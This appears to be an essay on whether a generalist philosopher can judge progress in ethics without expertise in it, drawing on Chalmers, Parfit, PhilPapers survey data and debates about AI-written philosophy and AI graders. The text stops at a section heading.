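# Can Philosophical Progress in Ethics Be Judged Without Expertise in Ethics?

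## What does it mean to judge progress in ethics without being an ethicist?

Journal referees, prize committees and grant panels decide which new work in moral philosophy counts as an advance. Some of these judges are not ethicists, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some think a good general philosopher can judge the work with little knowledge of ethics. Others think nobody can recognise a good ethical argument without knowing the arguments, objections and replies that came before it.

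Suppose a foundation asks a philosopher of language, who works on the meaning of conditional sentences, whether a new paper in ethics advances the field. The paper's author may be a person or an AI system. The paper argues against average utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if the people in it are better off on average. It describes ten people whose lives are nothing but torment, each at a welfare level of −100, and then adds ten more people in torment, each at −90. The average rises from −100 to −95, so average utilitarianism implies that adding the ten tormented people made things better. The paper claims that it did not, and concludes that average utilitarianism is false.

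The philosopher of language can check the arithmetic without knowing any ethics, and she finds the argument hard to resist. But she may not know that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the last century, published a similar objection in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. She might reread the paper many times without finding this out, whereas an ethicist who works on the value of populations would recognise the objection within a paragraph.

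The paper belongs to first-order ethics, which is about what is right, wrong, good or bad. One first-order question is whether average utilitarianism is true. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, lists its falsity among the non-obvious things that philosophers plausibly know. (Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous philosophy blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI.) Metaethics is about the nature of moral claims. A metaethicist might ask whether moral facts are just facts about what we would value under idealised conditions, and two people could agree about that while disagreeing about average utilitarianism. Metaphilosophy is about what philosophy is, how to do it and what counts as success in it. One metaphilosophical question is whether moral philosophers should be trying to discover moral truths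 or helping the rest of us see what we would have to give up to accept each moral theory. Whether the philosopher of language is fit to judge the paper on her desk is also a metaphilosophical question.

### Five questions for a judge

A judge of progress is anyone who must decide whether a piece of philosophical work advances its field. The decision involves at least five questions:

- Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
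- Are the premises credible?
- Is the argument new?
- Has someone already answered it?
- Does it matter?

In the paper on average utilitarianism, the conclusion plainly follows. If a theory implies something false, the theory is false. Longer papers are harder to judge, because the judge has to find unstated premises and words that change their meaning partway through, but philosophers of language do this as part of their job. Software can do some of this work. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, two philosophers who now work in the AI and software industry, are building an AI system for philosophy called Pensatura. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) presents the prototype to other philosophers. It checks formalised arguments using Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a premise about torment, but not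 whether the premise is true.

The credibility of the premises is therefore a separate matter. Most readers will immediately accept that adding tormented people cannot make an outcome better. A critic might reply that the example misleads them because they are reacting to the cruelty of creating such people, while the theory only ranks outcomes. That reply is a potential defeater, a consideration that removes or weakens the support an argument gives its conclusion. The judge has to think of the reply or have read it, and then decide whether it succeeds.

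Whether an argument is new is a separate question from whether someone has answered it. A new argument can already have an answer, if a reply to some older argument also covers it, and an old argument can still be unanswered. Suppose that defenders of average utilitarianism have proposed an amendment that avoids the torment case. A paper that repeats the case adds nothing if it ignores the amendment, but it may add a good deal if it shows that the amendment fails. To tell these papers apart, the judge needs to know the argument's dialectical standing, meaning which objections to it have been answered, which have not, and which replies have failed.

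Finally, a new and unanswered argument may still not matter. If nobody defends average utilitarianism any more and no other position rests on it, another refutation of it changes little. How much a result matters also depends on what counts as progress in ethics, which is disputed.

Actual panels do not separate these questions so neatly. The research group AI Impacts listed its judging criteria in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, which announced a $25,000 prize pool. The judges were to ask whether an entry dealt with an important facet of the topic, whether it contained good analysis or valuable new ideas, whether the writing was clear, succinct and "epistemically appropriate", and whether it offered something they would be excited to see others build on. These criteria count importance twice and treat novelty only as an alternative to good analysis. None of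 them covers whether anyone has already answered the entry's argument, though a judge who knew the answer could presumably count it against the analysis.

### The separation view, the dependence view and a view between them

The separation view is the claim that a judge of progress in ethics needs little first-order ethical expertise. Its defenders have in mind a generalist who is skilled in philosophical reasoning but does not know the literature on the question at issue. They need not hold that ethics is easy or that anyone could referee for an ethics journal. They argue that bad reasoning looks much the same in every field. A circular argument about promises, for example, has the same fault as one about numbers. They add that ethics has few data that only insiders can read. Much of its evidence consists of judgements about cases, like the one about torment, and the philosopher of language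 can make those judgements as well as anyone. A good paper also supplies much of the background that the generalist lacks, since a competent author sets out the known objections and replies to them.

Defenders of the view can also appeal to the generation-evaluation gap, the difference between being able to produce good work and being able to recognise it. Few philosophers could write like Parfit, but many can tell that he is very good, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks the same is true throughout philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog bases a plan for AI on this gap. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on their philosophical reasoning, the improved systems would grade the next generation, and so on, with each set of graders assessing work somewhat above its own level. They would score the reasoning and not whether they agreed with the answer, though a wild enough answer would suggest a mistake in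 the reasoning. These graders are less able than the author they assess, whereas the philosopher of language may be just as able as the author but not have done the reading. The separation view needs the gap to cover her case as well, which is a further claim.

The dependence view is the claim that judging progress in ethics requires deep command of its arguments, objections and literature. On this view, the proper judge is a specialist judge, someone who knows the literature on the question at issue. The better version of the view relies on a point about arguments, not on the claim, sometimes read into it, that ethicists see moral truth more clearly than others do. How far an argument supports its conclusion depends on its defeaters, and no paper lists all of them. An author may leave out an objection for lack of space, from ignorance, or because it is fatal. A reader who does not know the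 debate cannot distinguish a worry that nobody has raised from one that specialists answered thirty years ago.

Reading may also change how a judge evaluates. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI and philosophy, divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and letting past arguments change how one proposes and evaluates. These changes happen in what he calls a hidden state, which an observer cannot inspect. Dai doubts that a machine learning system trained to imitate only the evaluating would be safe to rely on in the long run. If his model also fits human judges, years of argument about populations have changed which premises the specialist finds plausible, as well as giving her more objections to draw on. Giving the philosopher of language a reading list the night before would not have the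 same effect.

Dai's contrast with mathematics supports the same side. A proof settles a mathematical debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing flaws. In philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough. Judging a single paper then means judging one move in an unfinished exchange, which is hard to do without knowing the earlier moves. A defender of separation could answer that referees only have to judge whether the move was good, not settle the debate.

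On the intermediate view, a judge can answer some of the five questions without expertise in ethics, but not others. The obvious division is for the generalist to judge whether the conclusion follows, and for the specialist to judge whether the argument is new and whether someone has answered it. It is less clear who should judge whether the premises are credible and whether the result is important, and people who hold the intermediate view may disagree about this. The view also suggests that judges could share the work, with the generalist checking what she can and taking a specialist's word for the rest. Some philosophers distrust such reliance because they think people should think philosophical questions through for themselves. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a paper from the Aristotelian Society, defends this reliance, at least within research programmes, but reaches a more ambivalent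 conclusion about whether such programmes should calm anxieties about philosophical progress.

### What a judge might know

Some of the disagreement arises because "expertise in ethics" can mean three things. It can mean general reasoning skill, such as the ability to spot a gap in an argument or build a counterexample. It can mean knowing a literature, including who argued what, who replied, and how the debate went. Or it can mean having correct moral beliefs. A person can have any of these without the others. A thoughtful nurse may have sound moral beliefs without having read any moral philosophy, and a scholar may have read everything on average utilitarianism and still accept it, which is a mistake if Bentham's Bulldog is right.

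The dispute between separation and dependence is mainly about whether a judge needs to know the ethics literature. Both sides want a judge who reasons well. Neither sees much reason to require correct moral beliefs, because people who disagree about ethics would then disagree about who may judge it, and a Kantian could reject every utilitarian judge. A judge's moral beliefs still matter, though. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning might only make a person's beliefs more coherent, so someone who started from the wrong intuitions could reason carefully and still be wrong. The ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian one. If so, a judge who reasons well will not always know which premises to believe.

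Knowing about philosophy is also different from being good at it. Dai uses "metaphilosophy" for the study of how philosophy works, including how people do it and how one might automate it, and "philosophical competence" for the ability to do philosophy well. He points out that a person could discover a procedure for doing philosophy and be unable to carry it out efficiently, even though metaphilosophy is itself a part of philosophy. There are also familiar cases of philosophers who argue superbly without a worked-out account of what they are doing. So a judge could have an excellent theory of philosophical progress and still misjudge a particular paper.

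Dai also allows that philosophical competence may be several abilities instead of one. The philosopher of language's record in her own field is strong evidence that she will judge ethics well if competence is a single ability, but weaker evidence if it is several. In that case, someone would have to check how she does on ethics in particular.

### Who has to judge

Referees are the most familiar case, and their verdicts matter to people who never see the reports. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), published on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, describes a journal's acceptance as evidence about evidence, because a reader who has not yet assessed an article learns from it that several experts judged the article worthy. That evidence is only as good as the referees' ability to judge, and their workload is growing. Weinberg (2026)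 reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that some journals have received large numbers of AI-generated submissions. *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, has knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote. The article's thesis came from the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who describes the collaboration in a guest post, *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*.

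Prize-givers and funders face the same decision when they award money. For 2027, the Marc Sanders Foundation is adding a one-time prize for AI-assisted essays in the philosophy of mind to its traditional prize in that field, and it has raised both awards from $5,000 to $20,000. Entrants for the new prize must remove anything that would disclose how a model helped (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*), so the judges will have to rely on the essay itself.

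Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) is even closer to the case of the philosopher of language. The competition, run with funding from Forethought, invited essays on any philosophical topic, provided that an AI system did most of the writing. One committee judges all the essays. It includes Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics, and Matthew Mandelkern, who works on language, so either could be asked to judge an essay on average utilitarianism. The philosopher Brian Leiter's blog calls the judges good but notes a skew towards fairly technical areas of philosophy (Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026)).

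The people with the most at stake may be those who want to act on philosophical work that AI systems produce. Clay gives the example of an AI laboratory that must decide how much authority to grant a research system that helped design the tests it has passed. The answer rests partly on ethical premises about risk, responsibility and when delegation is justified, and the laboratory may have no ethicist on staff. Clay wants Pensatura to supply such answers on demand. His standard is close to the dependence view, since an adequate answer "commands the strongest relevant scholarship" and confronts serious alternatives. Somebody still has to decide whether an answer meets that standard, and he is asking other philosophers to help work out what would count as success.

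## What counts as progress in ethics, and what must a judge of it know?

Whether the philosopher of language can judge the paper on average utilitarianism depends partly on what counts as progress in ethics. Philosophers have several accounts of progress in their subject. On one account, the paper advances ethics only if it brings more people to the truth about average utilitarianism. On another, it is enough that the paper helps readers better understand what the theory commits them to. She would need to know different things to judge the paper on each account.

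### Agreement on true answers

David Chalmers measures progress by "collective convergence to the truth" in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He considers the questions that people in a field regard as the big ones at the start of a period, such as what the fundamental principles of morality are. The field converges on an answer if its members agree on it more at the end of the period than at the start, and this is progress only if the answer is true. Chalmers accepts that there are other kinds of progress, but he is sympathetic to giving this kind a certain primacy because most analytic philosophers put forward theses and argue that they are true.

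By this measure philosophy has done much worse than the hard sciences. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

The best figures for ethics come from the PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the 2020 results, from 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. In normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality. Deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences, got 32%. Consequentialism, on which only the consequences matter in the end, got 31%. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and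 18% gave some other answer.

To compare their 2020 survey with one they ran in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at similar departments and at people who endorsed a single theory. Deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5% and consequentialism from 23.6% to 21.3%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%. A rough measure of agreement is the chance that two philosophers, picked at random from those who endorsed exactly one of these three theories, endorsed the same one. That chance was 34.0% in 2009 and 33.6% in 2020, and with three theories it cannot fall below 33.3%. So in both years, philosophers who picked one of the theories were about as divided as they could be.

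But eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and the question was very general. Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. In 2020, 75% of those who answered thought capital punishment impermissible, and 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. The 2009 survey did not include these questions, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether agreement on them has grown. Even if it has, philosophers may not deserve the credit. Chalmers suggests that philosophers now agree that all people are equal, but he thinks this reflects a wider change in society.

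Suppose a new defence of consequentialism wins over a fifth of all deontologists. On this account, whether that is progress depends on whether consequentialism is true, so a judge would have to answer one of the hardest questions in ethics. Knowing the literature would not be enough, since people who know it equally well disagree. She would have little trouble telling whether the question is a big one, though. Chalmers thinks any philosopher could easily list about ten big questions, and that the lists would overlap a good deal.

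Originality matters little here. If someone restates an old argument so clearly that half the profession finally accepts its true conclusion, the field has converged on the truth. A brilliant new argument that persuades nobody produces no such convergence, though a referee would ordinarily prefer it. It does matter whether someone has already answered an argument, because specialists who know a good reply are unlikely to change their minds.

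### Could an outsider count heads?

A judge who cannot tell which moral theory is true might use agreement as a sign of truth. She could do this without knowing any ethics, by polling ethicists before and after a debate and counting the debate as progress if more of them held the same view at the end.

A mathematical argument supports this. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups voting on a question with two possible answers. If the voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. For example, if 101 philosophers each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority has about a 2% chance, and the judge would do better to believe the opposite of the majority view.

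Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that for many questions we have no good reason to think philosophers are on the right side of that line. Her worry is myside bias, the tendency to look for, produce and weigh evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. She does not think philosophers copy each other too much, because although they read each other's work, they rarely adopt a view just because a leading figure holds it. In a 1979 experiment on myside bias, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later work found that intelligent people are no less prone to the bias.

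If philosophers reason like this, they will tend to keep the view they started with, whether it is right or wrong. The majority view at the end will therefore largely reflect what people thought before they began. One would already need to know the right answer to find out whether those first opinions were reliable.

Smith expects the bias to be weaker on narrow or technical questions. People arrive at university with convictions about how to live, but few have convictions about whether a particular version of utilitarianism is consistent. Agreement on that question might therefore be evidence of the truth, although students can also become strongly attached to technical views they learn from their teachers. She concludes that we lack good reason to treat agreement on any given philosophical question as a sign of truth, which is a weaker claim than that agreement is misleading.

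A head-counter could also avoid some of the problem by counting changes of mind. If many committed consequentialists abandoned their view after reading an argument, myside bias would not explain it, because that bias favors the view they already held. Among people who answered both of Bourget and Chalmers's surveys, the share endorsing only consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, but the survey did not ask what had changed their minds. To trace the change to a particular argument, the head-counter would need to know what these people had been reading and how the debate had gone, and she was trying to judge progress without that knowledge.

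The judge must also decide whose opinions to count. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer, 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured deontology at least in part, compared with 37% of everyone else. The specialists may know better, or people with deontological leanings may be more likely to take up the subject. The gap is far larger in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists and 17% of other philosophers favoured theism, but few people would conclude from this that God exists. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data provide no evidence about whether specialist opinion correlates with the truth.

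Most judges can't rely on a count of expert opinions anyway. A referee sees a paper before the field has reacted to it, so there are no opinions to count. She could ask some specialists what they think, but then they would be judging the paper for her. Once the field has reacted, an outsider can count opinions, but she still depends on the ethicists' expertise, because their vote is worth something only if they weighed the arguments themselves. In Smith's example, 99 of 100 voters believe something only because the hundredth believes it, so their unanimous opinion is no better than one person's. If ethicists also formed their views by counting opinions, their agreement would not reflect anyone's assessment of the arguments.

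### Questions answered and replaced

In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), by contrast, Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls a reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have answered a reasonable number of the big questions of the past. He thinks we overlook this because the topics stay the same. When philosophers answer one question, they move on to a similar one, and to someone who doesn't look closely they still seem stuck on the first.

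Equality is a good example from ethics. Philosophers once seriously disputed whether all people are moral equals. Hardly any do now, but philosophers still argue about equality. The economist Amartya Sen's 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* was about whether a just society should equalise people's welfare, resources or something else. That question makes sense only to people who already accept some kind of equality. Someone who knew only that philosophers argued about equality in both 1779 and 1979 would miss that the question had changed.

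On a related point, Chalmers thinks we should measure progress by agreement on the questions that were big at the start of a period, not on those that are big now. Disagreement is part of what makes a question big, so a list of today's big questions will make any field look stuck. This limits what the PhilPapers figures can prove, because the organisers wrote the original questions in 2009, largely about matters in dispute at the time. They would have had little reason to include a moral question that philosophers had settled a century earlier.

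He still doubts that this kind of success comes close to what the sciences have achieved. Some big questions have dropped off philosophers' list, but he thinks the proportion is smaller than in physics or mathematics.

To judge a paper by this standard, the philosopher of language would need to know what the question was. Suppose the paper argues that a just society should equalise opportunities. It might answer Sen's question, show that the question rests on a mistake and replace it with a better one, or change the subject. Someone who does not know why people asked the original question may mistake a change of subject for a replacement. Judging is harder still because, as *Are Philosophers Absurd?* describes, the profession has broken up the classic big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones. A paper on ten people in torment addresses a small part of the question of how to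 compare outcomes in which different people exist, which is itself part of the question of what we owe to future people. The judge has to know how these questions fit together to see what has been settled.

Sometimes, though, her training would help. Chalmers thinks that many philosophical disputes are partly verbal, meaning that the two sides use a key word differently and are each right in their own sense. A philosopher of language is well placed to notice that one author uses "ought" for what would be best and another for what a person could be blamed for not doing. Showing this might resolve the dispute. But she would have to check how both sides had used the word, and they may have noticed the ambiguity long ago and gone on disagreeing. Chalmers also doubts that the diagnosis works for the most fundamental questions, which he thinks include many about value and obligation.

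### Growth of understanding

Ethics might progress without answering its big questions, if philosophers come to understand morality better while still disagreeing about which theory is true. In *Thinking about Progress*, Finnur Dellsén, Insa Lawler and James Norton describe an account of philosophical progress as increasing understanding, alongside rival accounts based on truth, knowledge and problem-solving. In *Philosophical Methodology*, John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau take theoretical understanding to be the goal of philosophical inquiry. Many philosophers seem to agree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 56% of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both.

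The trolley problem shows what this might look like. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In 2020, 63% of philosophers thought one ought to divert it. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge in front of the trolley. Only 22% thought one ought to push him, and 56% thought one ought not to. Each act kills one person and saves five, yet philosophers judge them differently. A paper that explained the difference would improve our understanding of when it is wrong to harm people, even if committed consequentialists still thought one should push.

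The philosopher of language might read a paper whose explanation is that pushing the man uses him as a means to save the others, while the death of the person on the side track is only a side effect. She may well feel that she now understands something new. Specialists know a third version, due to Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. His death is then a means, yet many people still think it permissible to divert the trolley. The author may have a reply, but if he does not mention Thomson's version, the philosopher of language has no way of knowing that it challenges his explanation.

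Another reason her new understanding is not good evidence of progress is that a textbook chapter on the trolley problem would also have taught her a great deal without advancing the field. To judge whether a paper adds to what people in the field understand, she has to know what they understood before it.

It is not clear whether understanding is a humbler goal than truth. Chalmers thinks philosophers who turn to understanding because they lack answers are settling for somewhat less, since many of them took up philosophy to find out what is true. Smith denies that understanding is a consolation prize. She asks how we could make good decisions about protecting democracy without understanding what we are trying to protect and why it might be worth protecting. She also follows Russell in thinking that philosophy can enlarge our sense of what the answers might be.

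They may mean different things by "understanding". One can understand a debate, in the sense of knowing the available positions and their drawbacks, without knowing which position is true. Understanding why it is wrong to push the man requires an explanation that is at least roughly correct. A judge of progress in this second kind of understanding faces much of the difficulty she faced when progress meant agreement on the truth. If she is judging whether a paper improves our understanding of the debate, she can set aside which position is true, but she needs to know the debate even better.

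### Clearing the field

Ethicists have been better at showing what is false than at establishing what is true. Chalmers ran an informal internet survey of philosophers, asking for arguments that nearly all philosophers regard as establishing their conclusions. One suggestion was the organ donation argument against simple versions of utilitarianism. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person and distributing the organs. If the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare, the surgeon should apparently do this, but almost nobody believes that. The great majority of the suggestions were, like this one, arguments against fairly specific views.

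An argument like this does not eliminate utilitarianism, because utilitarians can distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. A surgeon who decided each case by calculating welfare would make terrible mistakes and frighten patients away from hospitals, so utilitarians can recommend that surgeons follow a strict rule against killing. Chalmers gives this view, two-level utilitarianism, as an example of a sophisticated view that survives an argument against a cruder one. In what he calls "eliminative progress", philosophers eliminate a small region of possible views, defenders of the larger position retreat to what is left, and the process repeats at a smaller scale. Whole positions such as utilitarianism or deontology rarely disappear.

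He thinks this happens because philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that an opponent can deny without weakening their own position too much. In science and mathematics, arguments start from observations or axioms that hardly anyone will give up. A utilitarian who sees where the organ argument leads can accept that the surgeon should kill, and treat our horror as an understandable reaction that is not a reliable guide to right and wrong in such a strange case. The philosopher of language can consult her own reaction to the case, but she will find it harder to estimate how much dismissing that reaction weakens the utilitarian's position, because this depends on what else utilitarians have had to say to answer other objections.

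The paper on average utilitarianism is also meant to rule out positions, but it rules out nothing new if the theory's defenders have already retreated in this way.

A new distinction can also be progress when it separates views that people had confused. Distinctions are easy to invent, and most are useless. The distinction between what makes an act right and how to decide what to do is valuable because people had been using objections to one as objections to the other. A judge would need to know about this confusion to see why the distinction matters.

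Ethicists also prove that several principles, each of which seems obviously true, cannot all be true, as they have done with principles for comparing populations. These proofs are the easiest kind of progress for a generalist to judge. She can check every step without believing any of the principles, so her own moral views matter less than usual. She would still need to know whether people in the debate want to keep those principles, and whether anyone had already derived the same conflict from weaker ones, in which case the new proof might add nothing.

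Peter van Inwagen, a metaphysician, calls an argument successful if it would convince ideal reasoners who started with no opinion on the question and heard an ideal opponent raise the best objections to each step. Chalmers thinks human philosophers are too far from ideal for anyone to tell from their disagreements which arguments meet this standard. In one respect, though, a generalist like the philosopher of language is the right audience, because she comes to average utilitarianism with an open mind, while many ethicists made up their minds about it years ago. But she has only the paper, with no opponent to raise the best objections to it.

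### Is there any progress to judge?

Eric Dietrich thinks that all this effort has produced no progress. In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011), he argues that philosophers are still working on the same problems as the ancient Greeks. His view has some support in ethics. The most popular moral theory in the 2020 survey was virtue ethics, and its most famous defender is Aristotle. If chemists today were evenly split between three theories, and the most popular one had its classic statement in the fourth century BC, we would doubt that chemistry had made much progress.

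Smith rejects the argument for this kind of pessimism that philosophy has made no progress because philosophers have not reached a consensus on any question. She denies that progress requires consensus. If agreement among philosophers is not a sign of truth, we can learn little from its absence about whether they have made progress. One can also question the claim that there is no consensus. Hardly any philosopher now thinks that the organ donation argument does no damage to the simplest form of utilitarianism, although some are willing to accept its conclusion.

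Aristotle's popularity is also weaker evidence than it looks. He never had to consider two-level utilitarianism or explain why one may divert a trolley but not push a man into its path. Someone who defends virtue ethics today has to address both, and if she can, her view has survived tests that his had not faced. That seems to be some progress, even if it is not convergence on the truth. Few philosophers side with Dietrich. In the 2020 survey, 4% said there was no philosophical progress, 47% said there was a little and 42% a lot. However, philosophers have an obvious interest in the answer, and counting heads is no more reliable here than it was before. Specialists in metaphilosophy were also more likely than others to deny that there is any philosophical knowledge (12% compared with 3.5%).

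If Dietrich is right that today's ethicists have got no further than the Greeks, there is no progress to judge, and a prize committee would have to reward something else, such as ingenuity or rigour. But a person could not reach his position without knowing what both the Greeks and today's ethicists have said.

The table shows, for each of these accounts, whether a judge needs to know the literature to answer each of the five questions. "Yes" means that she does, and "partly" means that she can make a start without it. A dash means that the answer doesn't bear directly on whether there has been progress.

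| What progress is | Does the conclusion follow? | Are the premises credible? | Is it new? | Has someone answered it? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on true answers | No | Partly | – | Yes | No |
| Questions answered or replaced | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth of understanding | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Refutations and distinctions | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
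| Proofs that principles conflict | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is no progress | – | – | – | – | – |

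## How much can a judge tell from the argument itself?

On every account of progress, the philosopher of language can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing the ethics literature. Defenders of the separation view think she can judge much more from the paper alone. They think a trained reader can find certain faults in an argument on any subject, and that people generally recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it.

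### Faults a generalist can find

At least five kinds of fault are visible on the page:

- Invalid steps. "No single car makes the city's air noticeably worse, so all the cars together don't either."
- Equivocation. A key word changes its meaning partway through.
- Circularity. One of the premises already assumes the conclusion.
- Inconsistency. An author counts animal suffering equally with ours in one section, and later ignores a harm because it falls only on animals.
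- Unclear terms. An author rests everything on "dignity" without giving the reader any way to tell which acts violate it.

Suppose a paper contains this argument:

> Parents naturally favour their own children. What is natural cannot be wrong, because to act wrongly is to act against our nature. So it is not wrong for parents to favour their own children.

When the author writes that parents "naturally" favour their children, the word seems to mean that parents everywhere tend to do this, which is true. But people everywhere also tend to envy their neighbours and want revenge, so in that sense plenty of natural behaviour is wrong. The claim that what is natural cannot be wrong is plausible only if "natural" means something like "in keeping with how human beings ought to live". An author who uses the first meaning in one premise and the second in the other is equivocating. If he uses the second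 meaning throughout, the argument is circular, because it assumes that parents ought to favour their children. The philosopher of language could work this out quickly without having read anything about the duties of parents.

Unclear terms also make other faults in an argument harder to find. The Conversation's *Philosophy versus science versus politics* lists vague and equivocal claims among the ways philosophers protect their favourite theories. A judge who can't work out what would count against a thesis can object to that, whether or not the thesis is true. In *Must do better* (2006), Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, argues that philosophers know more about truth and realism than they did forty years earlier because they have learned to state their intuitions with great logical precision. If he is right, a generalist can see one of the causes of progress, which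 is precision.

Precision can also mislead her. Restall (2025), in *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, argues that Williamson's idiosyncratic understanding of logic and semantics helps explain some of his surprising conclusions, such as that everything that exists exists necessarily. Restall thinks the arguments for those conclusions lose their force on a more orthodox understanding. A reader who checked only the steps would miss this, because the dispute is over the choice of formal tools. The philosopher of language would probably notice, but an ethicist refereeing the same work might not.

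Sometimes an apparent fault is a convention of the field. Philosophers who follow Thomas Aquinas have a detailed account of what is natural for human beings, on which friendship and raising children fulfil our nature and envy does not. One of them might write the argument about parents as shorthand, knowing that readers in that tradition could supply the missing steps. The philosopher of language would be right that the argument fails as written, but she might badly overestimate how hard it is to repair.

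Even a real fault may be only a symptom of the main problem. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, gives the example of the logical empiricists, who held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by logic alone or verifiable by experience. Critics soon pointed out that this principle is neither, so it is meaningless by its own standard. Anyone can follow that objection, but Williamson thinks the bigger problem was the theory behind the principle, which identified the meaning of each sentence with its own standard method of verification. Most sentences have no such method. We can verify that Jo is at home by ringing her, knocking on the door or looking through the window, and nothing in English makes one of these the standard method. A generalist who knew only the critics' objection might think the empiricists could save their theory by making an exception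 for philosophical statements.

The torment case is similar. Average utilitarianism makes the value of adding a person depend on how well off everyone else is. Adding someone with a welfare level of 50 raises an average of 40 but lowers an average of 60. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how well off the ancient Egyptians were, which Parfit thought was plainly irrelevant. The ten extra people in torment are a vivid example of this problem. Here the philosopher of language could find the general problem herself, using the definition and some arithmetic, if it occurred to her to look.

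### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to write?

A judge has to recognise good work as well as find faults, because a paper without visible faults can still be trivial. Bentham's Bulldog claims that people can generally recognise work better than their own, and cites Parfit as the example.

In some fields, a judge clearly doesn't need expertise to check an answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works without knowing how the answer was found or what other people have tried. A judge can also read the premises and steps of a philosophical argument, but the objections to it may not appear alongside them.

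In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its answer any number of times. If it can solve the problem, it eventually reaches the right answer and stops revising, but an onlooker can never tell whether it has stopped. Similarly, a judge who finds an argument convincing today can't tell whether philosophers will later revise its conclusion.

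A commenter on the essay at Forethought called the recognition claim "not at all obvious" and asked why anyone should believe it. Bentham's Bulldog offers the Parfit example and observes that people in other fields can also recognise work they could not produce. That is some evidence, but work in those fields may be easy to check.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai contrasts judging philosophy with judging AI-generated images, which at the time often showed people with six fingers or two thumbs. He expected developers to fix this eventually because anybody can see when a hand is wrong, but he thinks it is much harder to see how well an AI system is doing at philosophy. One commenter suggested that the landscapes in these images might be just as bad as the hands, and that people were less sensitive to the errors. A geologist might have noticed a river that could not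 exist. Faults like circularity may be similar to the extra fingers. Every trained philosopher has learned to look for them, but this doesn't show that an argument has no other errors.

Producing something well does not guarantee judging it well either. Dai added later that image generators had become much better at hands, but that the leading AI models of the day could not count the fingers in an existing picture. The picture showed eight fingers, but three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. Newer models may well do better, but the example shows that either ability can exist without the other.

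The recognition claim matters most for the "escalating ladder", Bentham's Bulldog's plan to have each generation of AI systems grade a better one. The plan works only if the graders can recognise better work at every step. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that recognising good work might stop being easier than producing it at some level, but would be a bit surprised if this happened abruptly.

Small errors could add up, though. Suppose graders have a 90% chance at each step of preferring a real improvement to a persuasive imitation, and that one mistake misleads all the later graders. The chance of making no mistakes in ten steps is about 35%. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several series of graders and trusting them where they agree. This would catch mistakes that only one series makes. But if the same human philosophers graded the first systems in every series, all the series might have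 the same blind spots and make the same errors. Fin Moorhouse, on Forethought's podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

The ladder might also produce excellent Kantians and excellent utilitarians who never agree. Bentham's Bulldog replies that philosophical competence must involve more than avoiding formal faults. The story that a leprechaun appeared in your bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished is consistent, but you know it didn't happen. So people have some ability to tell which consistent views are credible. If that ability is general, this helps the separation view, since the philosopher of language would have it too. But people agree much more about leprechauns than about ethical questions such as whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five.

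### Judging without feedback

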